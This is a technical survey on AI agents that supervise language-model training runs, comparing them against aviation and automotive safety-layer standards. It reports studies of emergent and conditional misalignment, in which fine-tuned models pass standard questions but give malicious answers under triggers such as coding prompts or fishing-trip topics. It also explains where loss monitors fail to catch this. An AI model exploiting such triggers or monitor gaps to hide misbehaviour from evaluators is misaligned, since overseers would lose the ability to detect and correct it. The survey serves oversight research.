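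Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the agent on five small training tasks. They ran each task once without the agent, then repeated it from the beginning seven or ten times with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Over the 47 guided rounds, the agent completed 1,207 actions at a cost of \$36.54. The best guided round beat the unguided one on every task. On film reviews, for instance, the validation loss fell from 0.354 to 0.220. But this compares the best of several guided rounds with a single unguided one, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues say that the scores are not controlled comparisons and that the limits they set cannot guarantee safe actions. For high-stakes runs, they recommend adding human approval, spending limits and rollback rules.

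### Changing the settings between runs

Supervisors can avoid many of these problems by changing settings only between training phases. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning on language models. An agent studies the measurements and charts from a finished phase, then proposes new settings and a checkpoint to resume from. Those settings stay fixed throughout the next phase.

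While a phase is running, another agent compares its progress with the best completed run every 15 minutes. This agent can only stop the phase or let it continue, so LLMZERO tunes training only between phases.

A bad choice of settings wastes at most one phase, because the earlier checkpoints still exist. In a music-theory task, the first phase reached a validation score of 70.0 percent. The agent then made the settings too cautious, and the score fell to 67.2. The agent reversed the main changes in the third phase, and the score rose to 83.0, then to 87.0 in the fourth.

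Fang and colleagues checked every observation in the agent's diagnoses along the best sequence of phases for each of four tasks, and found them all correct. But two of the 13 changes the agent made to the settings failed to improve the validation score, so an agent can describe a run accurately and still choose the wrong remedy. Because these 13 changes come from the most successful sequences, the success rate over all the agent's attempts was probably lower.

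The stopping agent ended 62 percent of phases early. On the music task, a search without it reached about the same test accuracy (82.8 percent, against 82.2 percent with it) but was less than a third as efficient. Some stops may have been unnecessary, but they did little harm because other branches of the search continued.

LLMZERO beat a conventional grid search, which tries fixed combinations of settings, by 6 to 15 percent on the four tasks. The detailed measurements also helped its agents. When Fang and colleagues removed every diagnostic signal except the reward, the average test score fell from 61.5 to 49.5 percent.

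This approach requires training repeatedly from saved checkpoints. Each task took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours for a model with four billion weights, even though the system trained only a small set of added weights. A laboratory that can afford only one full run of a much larger model can't try 16 versions of it, so it has to adjust that single run.

### What laboratories let agents do

Several developers have described using agents on their own training runs, but they say little about what the agents were allowed to do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the research team used Codex, its coding agent, "to monitor and debug the training run for this release". Codex tracked patterns during training and proposed fixes. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex could apply a fix to the live run.

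The Chinese company MiniMax describes a more independent agent in its announcement of the M2.7 model. The agent launches and monitors reinforcement-learning experiments, reads the logs, fixes code and submits the changes to the shared codebase. Researchers take part only in discussions and "critical decisions", and M2.7 handles 30 to 50 percent of the workflow. MiniMax doesn't define a critical decision or list the settings the agent may change on its own.

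*No Second Run* (2026) describes how SII and Xinxu AI trained 801-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights, over three months, with two shorter pilot runs and one main run. Agents searched for anomalies and traced their causes through more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 settings fields. For problems in the training data, the agents proposed fixes, while people decided which problems to investigate first and whether to approve each fix. According to the report, the team made the changes to the training settings.

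In each layer of the model, a *router* sends every piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. During the second pilot, agents found that layers 15 and 18 were overloading some experts, although the average across all layers looked normal. They traced the problem to a change in the code for the penalty that keeps the load even, and to how that change interacted with the optimiser. The team cut the penalty's weight a hundredfold, lowered the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005 and gave the router a different optimiser.

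In the main run, the measure of imbalance in layer 15 was about 5, compared with more than 14 at the same point in the pilot, but it later rose sharply. The team changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

The agents also found problems that no loss threshold would reveal. When someone prompted a pilot model with only the word "deepseek", it produced what looked like a secret access key, followed by endless copies of a configuration file. Agents traced this to badly cleaned files in the training data. *No Second Run* reports five diagnoses that spanned several parts of the system, all completed in about a month. The developers estimate that such work can take months without agents, but they base this on experience, not a measured comparison.

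Other organisations let software monitor a system but not change it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a post-training system for large models in the DeepSeek-V4 family. The system logs measurements every 500 steps for human developers, who decide whether to pause training or change the data. The documentation describes the system's dashboard as "not a closed-loop controller". Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a related task, in which Claude is the first to respond to failures in the company's automated software builds and tests. The setup kit Anthropic offers others gives Claude read-only access, so it can diagnose a failure and alert people but cannot make changes.

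| System | What the agent does | Authority over a live training run |
|---|---|---|
| Codex at OpenAI | Monitors, debugs, proposes fixes | Not stated |
| M2.7 at MiniMax | Launches and monitors experiments, fixes code | Acts alone except in "critical decisions" |
| 801-30B agents | Find anomalies, trace causes, propose fixes | People approve data fixes, and the team changes settings |
| LLMZERO | Chooses settings between phases | Can only stop a phase |
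| AI Training Manager | Changes settings during the run | Acts alone within ranges and step limits |

One of the five diagnoses in *No Second Run* applies to any supervisor that restarts training. A large run splits each batch among many groups of chips. When the team resumed a run with a different number of groups, the data loader supplied the examples in a different order. Until the team corrected this, a resumed run could differ from the original even with the same weights and settings. An engineer who replayed a stretch of training to check whether an intervention had been necessary could have mistaken the effect of the new order for the effect of the supervisor.

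## Which safety-layer requirements can a training supervisor meet?

Rao and Advani's AI Training Manager limits the commands that a language model can send to a training run, but engineers require much more of a safety layer. The table compares published training supervisors against the main requirements, most of which come from ASTM's aircraft standard.

| Requirement | Published training supervisors | Could one meet it? |
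|---|---|---|
| A specific hazard, with a limit | Usually a threshold on a loss | Yes for divergence, not yet for the finished model's behaviour |
| A simple, assured monitor | Simple in the fixed-rule designs, assured in none | Yes |
| Independent measurement | A few use held-out data, many read the run's own logs | Mostly |
| Checks on incoming data | Rarely described | Yes |
| A switch that the main controller cannot bypass | Only where every update needs approval | Yes |
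| A recovery function for every covered state | No | By pausing, but not by rollback alone |
| A known response time | Polling intervals and time limits, but no full worst case | Yes |
| Bounded total effect | On the settings, in some designs | Yes for settings and weights, no for behaviour |
| Known fault coverage | A few figures from small networks | Only for listed faults |
| A specified rate of false interventions | No | Yes |
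| Detection of faults in the layer itself | Barely tested | Yes |

### The monitor and its data

The loss monitor in *K2-Horizon* checks for ten high losses in a row, which takes only a few lines of code. Engineers could prove that this code matches a written rule, or use the tools that Littlewood and Rushby recommend to generate a provably correct monitor from a formal statement of the property. Nobody can assure a large language model in this way, so it would have to stay outside the assured part of the system, and a fixed program would have to check its requests before acting on them.

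Independent measurement is a harder requirement to meet because many supervisors read numbers that the training program itself writes. If someone changes how that program averages the loss, the monitor applies its threshold to a different quantity from the one its designers intended.

Or's controller scores each update on its own held-out examples. Or reports that a rule based on the training loss detected failures later than the controller did and often raised false alarms, but gives no counts. The controller still runs inside the training loop, presumably on the same chips used for training. If so, a chip that silently returns wrong numbers could corrupt both an update and its score.

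A separate machine could load and score each checkpoint, so that the supervisor and the training run would not share a chip. But it would miss anything that happened between checkpoints. It would also depend on the same files as the run, and the same people would decide what counts as a good score.

### Is a checkpoint a safe state?

A checkpoint can restore the weights and optimiser state exactly, whereas no recovery manoeuvre can exactly restore an aircraft's earlier state. However, if the training state was already bad when the checkpoint was saved, restoring it brings back the same bad state.

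The repeated spikes in *K2-Horizon* suggest that a checkpoint can contain a fault before it shows up in the loss. Of the six attempts from step 199,500 that ran long enough, five spiked at nearly the same place. After a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, the replay passed that stretch without a spike. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed it, presumably from a new checkpoint saved during the replay.

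If both versions of the checkpoint were equally sound, a split as uneven as five of six against none of five would occur by chance about once in 77 times. The run presumably read the same data each time, so the difference is most likely in the saved state. The loss showed no sign of trouble when the run saved the first version.

A rollback often keeps the same data and settings, so the run can fail the same way again. It becomes a recovery function only if something else changes, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Pausing the run from any state keeps the weights from getting worse but doesn't repair them, so the team also needs an older checkpoint that it has good reason to trust.

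That checkpoint may no longer exist. The K2 Team deletes most of its checkpoints over time, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. If a problem takes weeks to appear, returning to a checkpoint from before it started could require repeating thousands of extra steps.

Whatever the team keeps, a rollback can't recover the computing time already spent or undo anything the model did outside the run. In later reinforcement learning, K2-Horizon's largest model acted in environments such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user. Restoring the weights would not withdraw a query already sent to an outside search engine. If a model could send real emails during training, its developers would need another safety layer to check each message before it is sent.

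### Response time and total effect

ASTM requires designers to quantify the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For K2-Horizon's monitor, that delay includes a wait of up to 30 minutes for the next reading and the time needed to relaunch the run. The earlier monitor in *K2-V2* checked recent losses at every step, so a faster check is feasible.

A training supervisor can also make the process wait, which no aircraft monitor can do. Or's controller holds each update until it has scored it, so a slow score delays the run but doesn't let a bad update through. This makes the requirement easier to meet in training than on an aircraft, except for actions that take effect outside the run.

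A training supervisor can enforce limits on total effect for the settings and, to some extent, for the weights. With its usual settings, AdamW can't move a weight by more than about seven times the learning rate in one step, not counting weight decay, a separate term that shrinks the weights. If designers cap the sum of the learning rates over a run, they also cap how far each weight can move. Neither cap limits the model's behaviour, because nobody knows in general how far the weights must move before a model starts to behave badly. Or's bound applies to a measured score, which is closer to behaviour, but the bound grows with every update.

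### Which faults would it catch?

A rule based on the roughness of the loss caught all 23 spikes in the small transformers that Karlov and Kravatskiy trained, which is the best measured coverage. With so few spikes, the rule could still miss as many as 12 percent of such spikes, at 95 percent confidence.

A rule's coverage on one network may also be a poor guide to its coverage on another. Karlov and Kravatskiy tested a different rule, meant to detect when someone had frozen part of a network, removed half its weights or cut the learning rate. It looked for changes in how the overall size of the weights varied. On the small image classifier used to tune it, when strong changes came at a fixed step, the rule caught all but one and raised no false alarms. When the timing varied, it missed some changes and raised alarms in normal runs. On ResNet-18 it detected every freeze but missed the removed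 weights and the learning-rate cuts.

Coverage also requires a working recovery function, and Rao and Advani acknowledge that their Manager cannot fix a failure if the remedy is not among its permitted actions. Engineers can measure coverage of known faults by causing each one on purpose, but they can't calculate it for a whole training run because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong.

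### When the loss is normal and the model is not

All of this assumes the hazard is a run that diverges or wastes time. If the hazard is a finished model that behaves harmfully, the training loss can be misleading.

The clearest evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*.

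In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

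Such a run looks successful on the usual charts, because the model is learning exactly what its data contain. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rose in most cases as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, and found that no run was clearly better behaved than another with matching training loss. A supervisor that could change only the learning rate probably could not have fixed the problem, even if it had detected it.

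Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in four fields. The reward eventually reached its maximum in all but one field, while the models became increasingly misaligned.

Other signals from inside the run have not proved reliable either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The gradient norm showed no clear spike as the model became misaligned, apart from one they considered spurious. The direction of the weight changes turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases.

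Rao and colleagues are also sceptical about how robust the effect is. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. Their results cast doubt on how large and lasting the effect is, but they did reproduce it, and one such case is enough to show that a healthy loss can accompany a harmful change.

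### Asking the model questions instead

A supervisor could test behaviour directly by questioning each checkpoint. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how this can fail. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked eight standard questions 100 times each. They repeated the questions, adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data.

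| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be an everyday topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest ordinary. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, matched the original model's.

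If a supervisor found no misaligned answers among 800, the $3/n$ rule would support a misalignment rate below 0.4 percent for those eight questions, but not for questions on other topics, such as fishing trips.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and their models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained hints of code. Passing the standard questions after such a repair may therefore mean only that the misalignment has become harder to detect.

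Reading the network's internal signals is more promising. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes revealed the misalignment before the models' answers did. They found it by comparing models they already knew were misaligned, so it detects a known kind of fault. Their work also predates the table above and doesn't settle whether the feature would reveal misalignment that appears only when something triggers it.

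Training loss is a poor sign of harmful behaviour, just as roll rate was a poor sign of a bus fault on American Airlines Flight 903. A loss monitor would miss these models even if it were formally proved correct.

### How standards would class a training supervisor

A safety function acts while a product is in use, but a training supervisor stops running before anyone uses the model, so safety standards would probably class it as a development tool, like a compiler. These standards would apply only if the model became part of a safety-related product, such as a car's braking system. If the product kept learning in use, its supervisor would become an on-line safety function and would have to meet the stricter requirements described earlier.

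*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that a development tool is trustworthy enough for its role. Three standards sort tools in different ways:

| Standard | What determines the class | Likely class if the supervisor can change the run |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 (aircraft) | Whether the tool can introduce an error or only miss one, and the level of the software | TQL-1 for level A software, down to TQL-4 for level D |
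| ISO 26262 (cars) | Whether the tool can cause or miss an error, and how likely later checks are to find it | TCL3, the strictest, if later checks could easily miss the damage |
| IEC 61508 (general) | Whether the tool's output contributes to the product | T3, the same class as a compiler |

An alarm that never changes the training run would usually fall into a less strict tool class, because it can miss an error but can't introduce one. It would be T2 under IEC 61508 and TQL-5, the least strict level, under DO-330. If the team didn't rely on the alarm as evidence, it might not need qualification.

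Qualifying a supervisor that changes the run would require a written specification, a fixed version, an analysis of how the tool could fail, and tests against the specification. At TQL-1, the work approaches what DO-178C requires for the most critical flight software. ISO 26262 allows several kinds of evidence, including past use, but for its strictest requirements it favours validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

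A fixed-rule verifier could pass such a process, but a hosted language model would be very unlikely to, because no specification defines the right answer to each report on a run and the provider may replace the model. The training code and the optimiser would also need qualification, since they affect the weights far more than the supervisor does.

Developers can often avoid this work by checking the tool's output. DO-178C requires qualification only when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies the result. Compiler errors, for instance, can show up when engineers test the compiled program. For a training supervisor, the equivalent is to test the finished model thoroughly. Conditional misalignment weakens that option, because a model can pass the tests and still carry the fault. ISO 26262 places stricter demands on a tool when there is less confidence that later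 checks will catch its errors.

### The numbers that nobody has measured

Most terms in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a monitored system are unknown for a large training run:

| Term | Meaning for a training run | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| $F_A$ | Harmful divergences per step | Roughly, from public logs |
| $P_{B1}$ | Chance that the monitor has a fault that could hide a divergence | No |
| $M_1$ | Missed divergences caused by shared logs, storage or chips | No |
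| $F_{B2}$ | False interventions per step, if the monitor is faulty | Related figures from small networks only |
| $P_{B2}$ | Chance that the monitor has such a fault | No |
| $M_2$ | False interventions caused by shared parts | No |
| $c_1$ | Cost of a missed failure | For lost computing time, but not for a harmful model |
| $c_2$ | Cost of a false intervention | Yes, mostly computing time |

Over 450,000 steps, the K2 Team rolled its largest model back 35 times after spikes, or about once every 13,000 steps. This is only a rough guide to $F_A$, because it leaves out spikes that a simple restart cured, and some rollbacks may have dealt with the same underlying problem.

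A monitor that reads only the loss misses essentially every case of harmful behaviour, so the rate of missed failures is about the same as it would be without a supervisor.

### A design that would close most of the gaps

Engineers could build a stronger supervisor from parts that already exist. The numbers below are only illustrative.

1. **A separate watcher.** A program on its own machine scores every checkpoint on its own data. It also asks behavioural questions, some of which borrow topics and formats from the current training data, since those are the likeliest triggers. The team keeps another set of questions that no decision depends on.
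2. **An adviser.** A language model may read the reports and suggest changes, but it has no other access to the run.
3. **A fixed-rule verifier.** It rejects any request outside the limits and never adjusts one to fit. The learning rate may vary only between half the planned rate and the full planned rate, so repeated changes can't build up.
4. **Limits on count and total.** The supervisor may order at most five rollbacks a day, each of at most 500 steps. The verifier stores the count on disk so that a restart doesn't reset it.
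5. **Escalation.** After two failed resumes from one checkpoint, the supervisor tries an older one. If that fails too, it pauses the run and calls an engineer.
6. **A default to pausing.** If the watcher sends no signal for ten minutes, the run pauses, just as a spring closes a plant's shut-off valve when the power fails.

These limits cap the damage a faulty supervisor can do. At ten seconds a step, a run completes 8,640 steps a day, and five rollbacks would discard at most 2,500 of them, or 29 percent. The team would also have to keep the last checkpoint that passed the behavioural questions until a later one passes.

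The design would still miss a behaviour that none of the questions triggered. Its main advantage over current supervisors is that engineers could test it by breaking it on purpose:

| Fault to inject | Required response |
|---|---|
| The loss log freezes at a normal value | Notice that the step number has stopped, then pause |
| Scores arrive from a different run | Reject them and alert an engineer |
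| The adviser always requests the most harmful change allowed | Keep the watcher's scores within their limits, or pause |
| The supervisor restarts repeatedly | Keep the count of past rollbacks |
| The newest checkpoint is damaged | Detect this and use an older one |
| The message to the engineer never arrives | Stay paused and try another route |

The harmful adviser matters most, because Rao and Advani's experiments included nothing like it. By the $3/p$ rule, 300 varied trials of one fault without a wrong response would support a failure rate below 1 percent for that fault. Engineers could run many of the trials on recorded logs, without any training. Testing the harmful adviser requires live runs, but small models would be enough for a first test. The team should also attach the supervisor to healthy runs and count how often it intervenes.

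### The case for less rigour

For most training runs, proving the monitor correct takes far more work than the risk justifies. A fine-tuning run that uses eight GPUs for three days at \$2 per GPU-hour would cost \$1,152, so a week spent on the proof would cost more than several ruined runs.

Simple remedies also seem to work. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the training of Ling, a language model with 300 billion weights. The training system skips an update when it detects a loss spike, mixes the skipped data into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. The developers report steadier training and consistent benchmark gains, but they give no formal guarantee.

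Even frequent false alarms can be tolerable in training. If a supervisor on a 450,000-step run raised them as often as Karlov and Kravatskiy's rules did, and each one sent the run back 125 steps, it would discard about 14,000 steps, or 3 percent of the run. No airline could accept needless dives at a comparable rate. ASTM already scales the required rigour to the possible harm. It also advises designers against using a safety layer to make up for a poor main controller, so a team with an unstable run might do better to fix the optimiser.

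This argument holds if someone notices the fault while a clean checkpoint still exists. That usually happens with a loss spike. It may not happen with bad fine-tuning data, because developers have no reason to roll back a model that passes the standard questions. Even then, the test before release is probably the best place for extra rigour, because a model that developers reject at that point has harmed nobody outside the run. The supervisor needs comparable rigour when the model can act on the outside world during training. It also needs care when it chooses checkpoints using the same questions as the release test, because each choice makes that test slightly less likely to reveal a fault.
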